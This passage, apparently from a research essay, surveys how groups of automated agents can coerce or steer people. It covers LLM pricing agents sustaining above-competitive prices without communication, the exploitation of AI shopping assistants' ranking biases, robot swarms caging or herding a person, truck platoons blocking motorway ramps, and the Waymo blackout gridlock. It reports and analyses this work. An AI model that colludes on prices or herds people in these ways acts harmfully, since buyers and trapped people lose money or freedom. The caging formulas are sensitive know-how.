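The word "collusion" fits this case awkwardly, because many economists reserve it for schemes of reward and punishment, and there is none here. Only the learner reacts from round to round, although the other seller chose its odds to suit the learner. It is rather like the neighbour who parks in front of a car that a stranger has already boxed in from behind.

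### When the sellers are different

In most of these experiments, a program competes against a copy of itself. Real competitors buy different software, have different data, and differ in how patient they are. Several studies have examined whether prices stay high despite these differences.

Keppo and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model from 2025, in the same simulated market. Through the instructions, they made each seller either patient (*δ* = 0.95) or impatient (*δ* = 0, meaning that only the current round should matter), and they ran each pairing ten times. Two patient sellers settled at 1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price. Two impatient sellers settled at 1.47, as theory predicts. A patient seller and an impatient one ended 10% above the competitive price. The two-price model doesn't explain that 10%, because in it a single impatient seller is enough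 to bring the price down to the competitive level.

The price rise shrank to 7% when both sellers were patient but one couldn't see its rival's past prices. In a typical run, that seller stayed at 1.60 and didn't respond to its rival's attempts to lead the price upwards, until the rival stopped trying and undercut it at 1.55. Pairing the language model with a Q-learning program kept the rise to between 2% and 8%, and the two never settled on a price. Pairing a larger DeepSeek model with a smaller one had little effect, and the price was still 21% too high. Data sharing among competitors is also the issue in the US government's case against the rent-software firm RealPage.

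These effects were weaker with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model from OpenAI. Two patient copies set prices 57% above the competitive level. Unequal patience reduced this to 36%, and unequal data reduced it to 42%. Even the unequal pairs charged 2.00 or more, which is higher than the price a monopolist maximizing its profit would charge. Keppo and colleagues ran each of these pairings only five times, but the results are a reason not to rely on differences between sellers to protect buyers.

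The number of sellers also matters, though less than the published percentages suggest. Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. All three figures use 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join, so solving the demand formula for each number of sellers gives larger markups than those reported.

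| Patient sellers | Final price | Competitive price | Rise | Share of the way to the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 26% |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price, perhaps partly because 2.00 is a round number. Prices fall with more than three sellers, but five sellers still charged well above the competitive level. The figure for five is, if anything, too low, because their prices never settled and it records only the lowest one.

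Four sellers can do much better than this, depending on the model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested eleven combinations of cheap models from four companies in four-seller markets, running each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. Four copies of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopolist could make, four copies of a small Google Gemini model captured 72%, and four DeepSeek models captured 24%. Four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 nano captured none, even though they weren't competing, because their prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying.

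Mixing the models had no consistent effect. The average over all mixed markets was lower than over all uniform ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Two Gemini sellers with two Claude sellers reached 92%, more than either model reached in a uniform market. Two Claude sellers with two DeepSeek sellers reached 33%, less than the average of the two uniform markets. When two GPT-5 nano sellers were combined with two Claude or two DeepSeek sellers, average profit was slightly below the competitive level. With one seller of each model the figure was 2%, the only statistically significant drop from the average of the uniform markets. Lee warns that the results for single combinations are fragile, since only this last one remains significant after correction for the number of tests, and only on one of the two tests used.

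The pattern probably comes from the models' opening prices. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds until these two models mostly stopped changing them, so markets that started higher tended to settle higher. Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets settled at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing. The models' notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

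A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the other three held the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round. Some sellers did undercut slightly. DeepSeek sellers settled about six cents below their Gemini rivals and earned more, and the Gemini sellers mostly tolerated it. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22% of the time, and Claude only 18%. Together with the weak reactions that Fish and colleagues measured, this suggests that language models keep prices high more through inertia than through the punishments described in the textbook account.

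The way a company connects a model to its market can matter as much as the choice of model. Bichler and colleagues compared two arrangements in the market where the cheaper seller takes every customer. In the first, the model read the full record of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round. Two sellers using this arrangement could keep prices high. In the second, the model saw only a summary of its own profits and, every 25 rounds, chose the odds the system used to draw its prices. Two sellers using this arrangement drifted towards the competitive price. When sellers with different arrangements met, one sometimes set a high price and the other learned to price just below it, which kept both prices above cost.

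The findings of Keppo and colleagues and of Lee therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Differences in patience and data tend to bring high prices down, because they make it harder or less worthwhile to match a rival's price increase. A difference in model brand can raise or lower prices, depending on the price at which each model starts and when it stops changing that price.

### What has happened in real markets

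All the evidence described so far comes from simulated markets with invented customers. The best-known study of real markets is Assad and colleagues' 2024 paper on German petrol stations. According to Lee, where only two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

That pattern fits mutual adjustment much better than it fits better software alone. If the programs had only made stations better at predicting demand, a station should have gained from adopting one on its own. But the stations chose when to adopt, so something else may have changed at the same time. Margins also can't establish what the programs had learned. The programs could have been punishing price cuts, or they could have got stuck at a high price like the Gemini sellers.

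Other field studies suggest the same. Lee cites Brown and MacKay, who found that prices rise for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology. A slow seller has little reason to cut its price if a fast one will match the cut within the hour. Musolff found patterns on Amazon that look like tacit collusion among repricing programs. Fish and colleagues cite research by Adams and others, which found that AI's share of pricing jobs has grown more than tenfold since 2010 and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. The markup finding is the weakest of these, because the firms that could afford AI pricing may already have been doing well.

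None of this research concerns language models. According to Fish and colleagues, Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have started to use generative AI in pricing. Keppo and colleagues judged such uses too recent to have produced much public data. Nobody has yet shown that language models have raised the prices real customers pay.

### Leading the buyer

Programs can also learn what a buyer reacts to and use it to influence the buyer's judgement, which overcharging alone doesn't do. Two lines of research describe how several programs might influence a buyer together.

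Many people now let an AI assistant shop for them, and these assistants have exploitable biases. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the list 77% of the time. Affonso simulates a platform, six sellers and one shopping assistant. The platform decides how much weight to give quality and how much to give sellers' bids for prominence when it ranks products, and it can also award badges. Sellers decide how much to bid and how heavily to doctor their product descriptions. The platform and the sellers both use Q-learning. The assistant is a formula rather than a language model. It scores quality against price, then adds points for a high position, a badge or a doctored description.

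Affonso measures the shopper's benefit as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. When only the platform learned, this benefit fell by 27.0%. When only the sellers learned, it rose by 9.6%, because the better products had higher margins and their sellers could spend more on descriptions. When both learned, it fell by 37.1%, more than twice the 17.4% expected from adding the two effects. A platform that ranks by bids lets poor products buy the top places, where doctored descriptions work best. The worst product's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

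The platform and the sellers each learn from sales that the other side's choices have affected, so their actions depend on one another. Affonso argues that raising prices this way needs no coordination, since the two sides never communicate or observe each other's strategies, but they still adjust to each other.

The result depends on the assistant's habits, which Affonso built into the formula using measurements of models that are now more than a year old. Without those habits, the harm disappears. It is also unclear what the shopper has lost, since the better product is still on the page, a little further down, and anyone who looked for themselves could buy it. The case resembles steering only if we think that people who let an assistant choose no longer really have the options it passes over.

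*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) models a market in which a few speculators have private information and trade through learning programs. The programs kept their profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent". In a presentation to a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) describes two ways this happens. The programs may learn to react to price movements in a way that keeps everyone trading cautiously, which Goldstein calls "artificial intelligence". In a very noisy market, they may instead discard good strategies too readily as they learn. This has the same effect, and Goldstein calls it "artificial stupidity".

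A later model, in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, gives the speculators programs that plan ahead. It also adds trend-followers, who buy when a price has risen and sell when it has fallen. The speculators buy heavily at the same time, which pushes the price up and draws in the trend-followers. The speculators then sell together, and the price collapses. They can also do this in reverse. Other traders, who would normally bet against such a bubble, have limited means to do so in the model.

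Each speculator only buys and sells shares, and no single purchase has to look unusual. The trend-followers lose money because the speculators have learned to set a trend for them to follow. But the trend-followers could ignore the trend or stay out of the market at any point, so they always have an acceptable alternative, and "mislead" describes what the speculators do to them more accurately than "coerce".

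## How can robots that follow simple local rules trap or herd someone?

Robots take up space, so they can keep a person in one place or move them somewhere else. Much of the research on how groups of robots could do this belongs to swarm robotics, the design of groups of simple robots that each react to whatever is near them, without a central plan. *A Comprehensive Review of Shepherding as a Bio-inspired Swarm-Robotics Guidance Approach* (Long, Sammut and colleagues, 2020) describes an early model that Craig Reynolds wrote in 1987 to animate flocks of birds. Each simulated bird avoids collisions, matches the speed and direction of the birds around it, and moves towards the middle of its neighbours. These rules produce a flock without any instructions for the group as a whole.

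### Closing a ring

Suppose six robots follow two rules. Each stays three metres from the same person, and each moves around that person towards whichever of its two neighbours is farther away. The robots on either side of the widest gap both move into it, so the gap shrinks, and the robots end up evenly spaced in a ring. The 2022 paper *Adaptive Multi-robot Implicit Control of Heterogeneous Herds* uses a more elaborate controller to spread robots evenly around a herd before they start to steer it.

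Whether the ring holds depends on the person inside. If they will walk through any gap they can fit through, every gap must be too narrow for them. When *n* robots of width *w* stand evenly on a circle of radius *R*, each gap is 2*R* sin(π/*n*) − *w*. If the circle has a radius of 3 metres, the robots are 60 centimetres wide, and the person can squeeze sideways through 30 centimetres, the ring needs 21 robots, because 20 would leave gaps of 34 centimetres.

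Far fewer robots are enough if the person keeps away from them. In *Herding by Caging*, Varava, Hang and colleagues call the robots herders and whoever they surround sheep. They assume that while the herders stand still, a sheep never moves closer to the nearest one. A sheep is caged if it can't get out without moving closer to the nearest herder. The cage holds if discs growing around every herder at the same rate would join into a closed ring around the sheep before any of them reached it.

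For an evenly spaced ring, Song, Varava and colleagues (2021), in *Herding by caging*, give the condition

*R* − *r* − *m* = *R* sin(π/*n*)

where *r* is the radius of the circle within which the sheep might be, and *m* is a safety margin. The sheep is always at least *R* − *r* from the nearest robot. The right-hand side is half the distance between neighbouring robots, which is the most room anyone can keep while crossing the line between them.

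With six robots, sin(π/6) is one half, so *R* = 2(*r* + *m*). If the person is within a metre of the centre and the margin is half a metre, the robots stand 3 metres apart on a circle with a 3-metre radius. The person is at least 2 metres from every robot and would have to come within 1.5 metres of a robot to leave. Six robots can therefore replace 21, even though the gaps between them are wide enough for a car.

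Three robots would also satisfy the equation, in a ring with a radius of 11.2 metres. (Two never can, because sin(π/2) is 1.) But the three would stand 19 metres apart, and would hold only someone who was very frightened of robots. The cage therefore depends on the assumption that people won't approach the robots.

The equation also shows that a cage can survive the loss of a robot. If one of the six rolls away, the other five can restore it by spreading out and backing off to 3.6 metres. In Song and colleagues' experiments, some teams re-formed after a robot broke down. The operators of a ring that repairs itself have the same excuse as in version B of the doorway example, but they don't need spare robots.

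Moving a cage is harder than forming one. Varava and colleagues let the robots move for a short time, during which the sheep may run in any direction, and then stand still while the sheep back away. The sheep can't escape during a move that lasts *T* seconds if

*d* − *g* > (*v*ₛ + 2*v*ᵣ)*T*

where *d* is the distance from the sheep to the nearest robot, *g* is half the widest gap, and *v*ₛ and *v*ᵣ are the speeds of the sheep and the robots. The robots' speed counts twice because a robot can approach the sheep while a gap opens elsewhere. In the six-robot example, *d* − *g* can be as small as half a metre. If the person walks at 1 metre per second and the robots at half that, each move has to last less than a quarter of a second.

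In simulations with four to seven robots, the planning program had 30 seconds to find a way through a narrow passage without breaking the cage. With four robots, it succeeded in 96% of runs at the widest setting and 45% at the narrowest. With seven robots, it succeeded in 79% and 26%. In the failed runs, the program ran out of time, and no sheep escaped. The program is a common controller because it plans the whole team's moves together. Simple local rules can close a ring, but the guarantee about moving the ring depends on this central plan.

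### Driving from behind

A sheepdog moves a flock without surrounding it. In the late 1990s, according to Long and colleagues, the Robot Sheepdog Project built a robot that gathered real ducks and drove them to a chosen spot. (The researchers had wanted to herd sheep, but ducks were easier to work with.)

Strömbom, Mann and colleagues (2014), in *Solving the shepherding problem*, give one of the best-known rules for doing this. Their simulated sheep mostly stand still when the shepherd is far away. When it comes near, each sheep moves away from it and towards the centre of its *n* nearest neighbours, while avoiding collisions. At every step, the shepherd does one of three things:

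1. If it is very close to any sheep, it stops.
2. If a sheep has strayed too far from the centre of the flock, it heads for a point just behind the sheep that has strayed farthest, in order to push it back.
3. Otherwise, it heads for a point behind the whole flock, on the side away from the target, in order to drive the flock forward.

The rule succeeded in all 50 simulations at every setting where each sheep responded to at least about 53% of the flock. It rarely succeeded when the sheep responded to only a few neighbours. The shepherd needs the sheep to hold the flock together, and it can't rely on that effect with a person standing alone.

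The simulated shepherd weaved from side to side behind the flock, as sheepdogs do. Earlier models included an instruction to weave, but this one weaved because it switched between collecting and driving. Strömbom and colleagues compared the model with satellite tracking of a working dog and 46 sheep in three trials. The dog divided its time between the two tasks much as the simulated shepherd did, and both were most often about ten metres from the centre of the flock.

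The rule is simple but not local, because the shepherd has to know where every sheep is. When Strömbom and colleagues built a shepherd that reacted only to its 20 nearest sheep, it brought in a flock of 201 in 56 of 100 runs. In the other runs, it tended to get stuck between two or more clusters. *Autonomous Shepherding Behaviors of Multiple Target Steering Robots* gives control rules that let several robots herd together without central coordination, although each robot still needs to know at least the direction of the goal.

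These methods fail if the sheep aren't afraid of the robot. *Re-Solving the Shepherding Problem* (Strömbom, Hoitt and Cloud, 2026) covers flocks in which some sheep follow the robot instead of fleeing from it. The robot checks whether the nearest sheep is approaching or retreating. If it is approaching, the robot leads by heading straight for the target. If no sheep is following, the robot goes back to herding.

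Strömbom, Hoitt and Cloud ran 100 simulations with 46 sheep for each of eleven mixtures of sheep that followed the robot and sheep that fled from it. A robot that could only herd delivered the whole flock only when every sheep fled, and one that could only lead did so only when every sheep followed. A robot that could switch between herding and leading delivered the whole flock with every mixture. It still succeeded when sheep changed their behaviour at random every other step, but took much longer.

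Leading matters for coercion because a sheep that follows willingly hasn't lost any options. But the program treats willing followers the same as sheep that are trying to chase the robot away, and Strömbom, Hoitt and Cloud point out that it works equally well on both. Seeing that all the sheep arrived therefore isn't enough to tell which ones followed willingly.

### What happens with people

Song and colleagues suggest that cages of robots could evacuate people in emergencies, and Long and colleagues list crowd control among the uses of shepherding. There seems to be no published experiment in which robots tried to trap a person, and an ethics committee might object to one. Existing studies test how robots slow people down, guide them or affect their mood.

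In *Pedestrian-Robot Interaction Experiments in an Exit Corridor*, Chen, Jiang and Guo (2018) had 11 people walk repeatedly down a corridor 4 metres wide while one robot moved back and forth across it. The robot's top speed was either 0.2 or 0.8 metres per second. People walked more slowly when the robot was there, and even more slowly when it moved faster. The effect was larger when they had been told to hurry.

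All the participants still got through, by walking towards the robot and going round it, which the sheep in a cage never do. They had been told to walk down the corridor and had only one robot to avoid, so they might behave differently inside a ring. But for a person who wants to leave, the figure of 21 robots is probably a better guide than six.

People also don't flee as predictably as simulated sheep. Long and colleagues describe a simulation in which the sheep ran at a slight angle instead of directly away from the shepherd. The shepherd struggled to guide them once the angles varied with a standard deviation of 8 degrees.

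Robots have had much more success when people trust them. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 112 participants in which a smoke alarm went off without warning. About 95% followed the robots' guidance to a distant, less familiar exit. According to *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023), a robot first led each participant to a cubicle to read an article. After the alarm, either one robot led the way out or three robots stood at different points along the route, each pointing to the next robot or to the exit.

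The three-robot version is the closest of these experiments to the doorway example. Each robot stays in one place and gives one direction, and together they lead a person past the exit they know. However, participants could still go back the way they had come. Wrong directions to the exit would have misled them, but trapping them would have required a further step, such as blocking the way back.

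Why people comply is less clear. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, describing another evacuation experiment, suggests that the robot may have become an "authority figure" under time pressure. In Nayyar and Wagner's earlier computer simulations, however, most participants followed a running crowd instead of the robot. A robot that can move the crowd might therefore move the remaining people without approaching them, much as Strömbom's sheep follow one another, though these experiments don't test that.

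Larger groups of robots also provoke stronger reactions. In a thesis on how people respond to swarms, Podevijn measured the heart rate and skin conductance of people exposed to increasing numbers of real robots, and found that group size affected their psychological state. The participants only watched, so the effort of controlling the robots can't explain the result.

In *From One to Many* (Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues, 2024), 18 people sat beside a small arena and used a button to keep between 1 and 15 moving robots from leaving it. When more robots were moving, participants felt more aroused (more alert or excited, but not necessarily stressed) and found the task harder. But the number of robots didn't significantly affect how pleasant they found the experience, and they were more absorbed in the task with several robots than with one. The robots were about 11 centimetres long, and the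 participants were outside the arena and in charge.

People who volunteer for robot studies may like robots more than most people do. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), which studied single robots passing people, says this bias is likely among its 32 participants, 20 of whom already had some familiarity with mobile robots. Someone nervous around robots might give six of them more room than these volunteers would, and so be easier to trap. It is a separate question whether a group of robots can pressure someone without blocking their way.

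### Why one robot's program may not show the herding

An inspector who reads the program of one robot in the hypothetical ring finds a rule about keeping a distance from a person and a rule about spacing between robots, and both look harmless. To see that the robots trap the person, the inspector has to map all six robots and the person together. Whether a gap is too narrow depends on the positions of two robots, and a narrow gap matters only if the person can't leave through another one.

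Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, argue that whether a pattern counts as emergent depends on what the observer perceives and already knows. They imagine an observer who comes across six agents moving steadily around a circle and can see their positions but not their programs. The observer can calculate the pattern's "circliness", which is the difference between the agents' largest and smallest distances from the centre, divided by the smallest. A perfect circle scores zero, whether the agents are reacting to their neighbours or following a choreographed routine like the drones in a light show. In Vega and Nowzari's view, only the process that produces the pattern can make the group a swarm.

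Trapping isn't subjective, even if it's reasonable to see emergence that way. Two observers can disagree about whether a ring of robots is a swarm and still agree that the person in the middle can't get out. Circliness alone can't show whether someone is trapped, because a ring around a person and a ring around a flower bed both score zero. A measure of trapping has to include the person's position and what they are able to do.

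One objection to using this research as evidence of hidden coercion is that people designed most of these robots to herd. The 2014 shepherd, for example, needs a target location, which anyone who reads its program will find. When a program contains a destination for other people or animals, its purpose is easy to see, and the designer is a good person to question first.

But it is harder to infer a purpose from the rule that forms a ring. Song and colleagues propose using the same kind of formation to protect a team of people or to isolate dangerous drones. Guards and captors could run identical software, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from the program alone. Uses can also change after the design is finished, so knowing what the designer wanted doesn't establish what the current operator wants. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo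 (2026) warns that data and algorithms move between civil and military uses.

The objection is stronger against the idea that robots might trap someone by accident. The shepherd's weaving shows that simple rules can produce movements nobody programmed, but it appeared in a program designed to herd. None of these experiments shows robots built for another job closing a ring around a person. Such a ring would most likely form in a fleet with ordinary rules about waiting near customers and keeping clear of other robots. A test for it would have to track the whole fleet and the people around it.

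## How can convoys of automated vehicles block or steer other drivers?

Robots in an open space have to surround someone to hold them. A driver on a motorway already has barriers on both sides and traffic in front and behind, so a single line of vehicles can keep the driver from reaching an exit.

With ordinary adaptive cruise control, a car uses radar to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and adjusts its speed to keep a gap the driver has chosen. Vehicles in a type of convoy called a platoon also exchange data such as their speed by radio, many times a second. When the first vehicle brakes, the others can brake almost immediately, without waiting for the gap in front to shrink. They can therefore drive much closer together than human drivers safely could.

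*Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Guanetti, Kim and Borrelli, 2018) gives two main reasons for building platoons: more vehicles fit on the same road, and trucks that drive close together burn less fuel because they meet less air resistance. *RLPG* (Yadavalli, Das and Won, 2022) also lists safer and more comfortable driving as expected benefits.

### How long a platoon closes a ramp

Suppose ten trucks, each 16.5 metres long, drive at 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second) in the lane next to a ramp, with 10 metres between them. The platoon is 10 × 16.5 + 9 × 10 = 255 metres long and takes 11.5 seconds to pass a fixed point.

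The platoon takes longer to pass a driver who is joining the motorway than one who is standing still. If she is doing 60 km/h, the platoon is only 20 km/h faster and takes 46 seconds to pass her. She would travel 765 metres in that time, but she reaches the end of a 150-metre acceleration lane in 9 seconds.

She can't slip in between the trucks either. If her car is 4.5 metres long and she wants one second's distance (22.2 metres) from the trucks in front and behind, she needs a gap of 4.5 + 2 × 22.2 = 49 metres. Even if she halves those distances, she needs 27 metres. In a 10-metre gap, she would have less than 3 metres at each end.

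Ten human drivers keeping two seconds apart would take up far more road, about 565 metres, but would leave nine 44-metre gaps, any of which a slightly impatient driver could use. Closing those gaps gives the platoon its main benefit, saving road space, but also blocks other drivers.

Drivers who want to leave the motorway have a similar problem. A driver doing 100 km/h in the next lane needs 1,275 metres to pass the whole platoon. If her exit is closer than that, she has to either slow down and pull in behind the last truck or miss the exit. *Coordinating Vehicle Platoons for Highway Bottleneck Decongestion and Throughput Improvement* (Čičić, Jin and Johansson, 2019) reports the concern that drivers in this position will brake excessively or cut into the platoon.

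She can usually drop back, and if she misses her exit, she only has to drive to the next one. A single platoon therefore delays people more than it traps them. It also resembles version A of the doorway example, since any truck behind the leader could slow down to let her in.

### When the whole road slows down

A platoon can also delay drivers who are far from it. Yadavalli and colleagues simulated a 1.1-kilometre, three-lane highway with one on-ramp, sending 3,600 vehicles an hour down each lane and 1,200 up the ramp. They put a platoon in the lane next to the ramp, timed to reach the merge after about 30 seconds, and added platooning in the other two lanes at a random moment.

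Small platoons lowered average speed only until they had passed. Large ones blocked merging cars for so long that traffic broke down and stayed slow long after the platoons had gone. Average speed fell by up to 47% with platoons of 20 vehicles and by up to 56% with platoons of 30.

When Yadavalli and colleagues made the merging drivers more assertive, traffic hardly improved, because the gaps were too small for even the boldest drivers to try merging.

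The simulated road was extremely busy, though, with 3,600 vehicles an hour in each lane. A real motorway lane rarely carries much more than 2,000. On a quieter road, a platoon of 20 might cause no more than a brief dip. But the simulated vehicles were only 4 to 5 metres long, so a platoon of ten trucks would probably be a longer obstacle than 20 of them.

*Analysis and Design of Vehicle Platooning Operations on Mixed-Traffic Highways* (Jin, Čičić and colleagues, 2020) models another way platoons can keep drivers from reaching an exit. Platoons arrive at random at a bottleneck, and a queue forms. If it grows back past an earlier exit, drivers heading for that exit get stuck in the queue, perhaps without ever seeing a platoon. All the platoons in the model are going straight on, so only ordinary drivers miss the exit.

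### Setting the speed of the traffic behind

A vehicle can influence the drivers behind it just by choosing its own speed. In dense traffic, when one driver brakes a little, the next brakes a little harder, and the braking spreads backwards as a stop-and-go wave. A car that leaves some room and keeps a steady speed can absorb the wave, so the cars behind it drive steadily too.

In an early test, 22 cars, one of them automated, drove round a 260-metre circular track. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the automated car reduced fuel use across the group by 43% and heavy braking by 98%. But the track had only one lane, so nobody could overtake it. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) also assumes a single lane, and leaves lane changes and overtaking largely to future work.

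In November 2022, the CIRCLES project, a group of universities working with carmakers, tested the idea by putting 100 cars with modified cruise control on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The cars were spread out among ordinary traffic rather than driving in a platoon, with perhaps 30 to 100 human drivers for each controlled car. The project aimed to make freeway traffic at least 10% more energy-efficient, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025).

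*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a central program, called the Speed Planner, that combined commercial traffic data about three minutes old with reports the controlled cars sent every second. The program then sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile network, and each car's own controller adjusted them to the traffic immediately ahead. Surrounding drivers had no obvious way of knowing that one program was coordinating these cars.

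The clearest published result comes from *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023), which used roadside cameras to track every vehicle around one of the 100 cars as it met a stop-and-go wave. The variance of speeds, a measure of how much they fluctuate, was 19.6 m²/s² among the cars in front and 9.4 among those up to 400 metres behind, a drop of 52%. The fluctuations returned beyond about 600 metres, and the wave continued in a lane without a controlled car. This is good evidence of a local effect, but it comes from a single wave, and the study measured speeds rather than fuel use.

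*Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles*, a project web page, reports an 8% fall in traffic density for the fleet as a whole. That is weaker evidence, because density also depends on how many people drive that morning. The other drivers slow down because the car in front of them has slowed down. The page compares the controlled cars to border collies managing a flock at a narrow gate, but sheep move because they are fleeing the dog.

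Čičić and colleagues propose using truck platoons as moving bottlenecks for the same purpose. Once a queue forms where a road narrows, fewer vehicles get through per hour. A slow platoon further back can delay the traffic behind it just enough to prevent the queue. In simulations, this cut the median delay by 75.6%. Even the trucks lost less time overall, because they avoided the jam.

These vehicles steer other drivers, in the sense of leaving them one acceptable choice, only if those drivers can't get past. Near Nashville, a driver who disliked the pace could use three other lanes. Čičić and colleagues designed a controller that can choose how many lanes a platoon occupies, and each extra lane it occupies leaves the drivers behind with one fewer lane for passing.

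Both projects aim to help the drivers they slow down, and most of those drivers would probably agree to it if asked. But the benefit depends on the goal the operator gives the program, and Lee and colleagues note that their framework allows "arbitrary objective functions". An operator could use the same speed targets to make one exit slower to reach than another, and a driver would notice only that the car in front was a bit slow.

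Hayat and colleagues' controller has some protection against this, because it normally keeps the target speed within set limits relative to the speed of the car ahead. They also had to prevent an accidental version of the problem. If the radar lost the car in front, the controlled car could underestimate the speed of traffic, slow down, and fall too far back for the radar to find the other car again.

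### Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

The blocking by platoons described above happened in simulations, but driverless taxis have obstructed real streets. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune (2025) reported, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service there, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go. The worker sends advice rather than taking over the driving, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains.

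Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the outage. However, the cars' requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike" that created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo considers the outage and the dark signals the main causes of the gridlock.

Suppose the remote workers can answer ten requests a minute. If five a minute come in, no car waits long. If fifteen a minute come in, a backlog of 100 cars builds up in twenty minutes, and the last of them will wait another ten. Each request is only a precaution, but it lengthens the wait for the cars that ask later.

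Waymo said in a filing to the state's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, officials showed video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. It also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which must be a count of stoppages if only 829 vehicles were there.

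Some of the robotaxis blocked one another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that clearing such a jam may require moving cars in a particular order, or several at once, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. This resembles version B of the doorway example, where moving one robot doesn't clear the doorway because another stands behind it.

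The blackout meets some of the conditions for collective coercion better than others. The stopped cars were part of the reason bus passengers and fire crews lost the use of streets. Coordination is debatable. The cars ran the same software for the same operator and waited in the same queue, so their delays depended on one another, but nobody had arranged for them to stop together. Not every car seems to have kept to the rules either, because some stopped in the middle of intersections, which traffic law generally forbids. Nobody was trying to make the people behind the cars do anything. So although the case is strong evidence that a cautious rule can close streets when a whole fleet follows it, it does little to show that fleets coerce people.

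Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and its Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) both said they were looking into the incident. The DMV was also drafting rules on the safety and responsiveness of remote drivers. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo revealed little in public at a January conference before the commission. In August, the commission approved the company's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

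Waymo paused its service during the blackout and directed its cars to pull over. Afterwards, it began giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they would hesitate less at dark signals. That doesn't help with other disruptions. Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again on the Fourth of July, and the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November, several caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

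Days later, Waymo agreed to pause its entire service before the next storm, according to *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026). A pause keeps the streets clear but leaves people without a taxi in bad weather.

### Opening gaps and shortening platoons

Engineers can easily miss problems like these when they test one vehicle at a time. The benchmark *Ego2Flow* (2026) instead scores driving software partly by its effect on surrounding traffic, including how many vehicles complete their trips each hour.

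The most direct remedy for platoons is to open a gap before a ramp. In the ten-truck example, one truck has to fall back 39 metres to widen the gap ahead of it from 10 metres to 49, and every truck behind it has to fall back too. If the truck slows by 5 km/h, this takes 28 seconds and almost 600 metres of road, so it has to start well before the ramp.

Yadavalli and colleagues had a roadside computer set each gap between 2 and 30 metres, according to the traffic. Compared with platoons that didn't adjust their gaps, average speed rose by 31.8% with 20 vehicles and by 66.3% with 30. Those gains probably don't make up for the whole slowdown, because a speed that falls by 47% and then rises by 31.8% is still 30% below where it started, although the two figures come from different sets of runs.

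A limit on platoon length is simpler, because it needs no roadside computer. If the driver on the ramp keeps to 60 km/h, she has 9 seconds before her lane ends, and 50 metres of platoon pass her in that time. Two trucks take up 43 metres and three almost 70, so only a two-truck platoon is sure to pass her in time. Jin and colleagues say platoons typically have 2 to 10 vehicles.

Limiting platoons to two trucks would reduce the road space and fuel they save. Ten trucks in one platoon shorten nine gaps, but the same trucks in pairs shorten only five, so they save four ninths less road space. They also save less fuel because fewer of them drive close behind another truck.

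Jin and colleagues prefer to coordinate the platoons with one another. A traffic manager can split them, or slow some down so that they reach the bottleneck at even intervals. The researchers prove that, in their model, suitable rules of this kind keep queues under control whenever total traffic is below the road's capacity. However, the platoons have to do some waiting along the way, and someone has to direct all of them, including those owned by competing companies.

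## Can many AI agents pressure or shut out one person?

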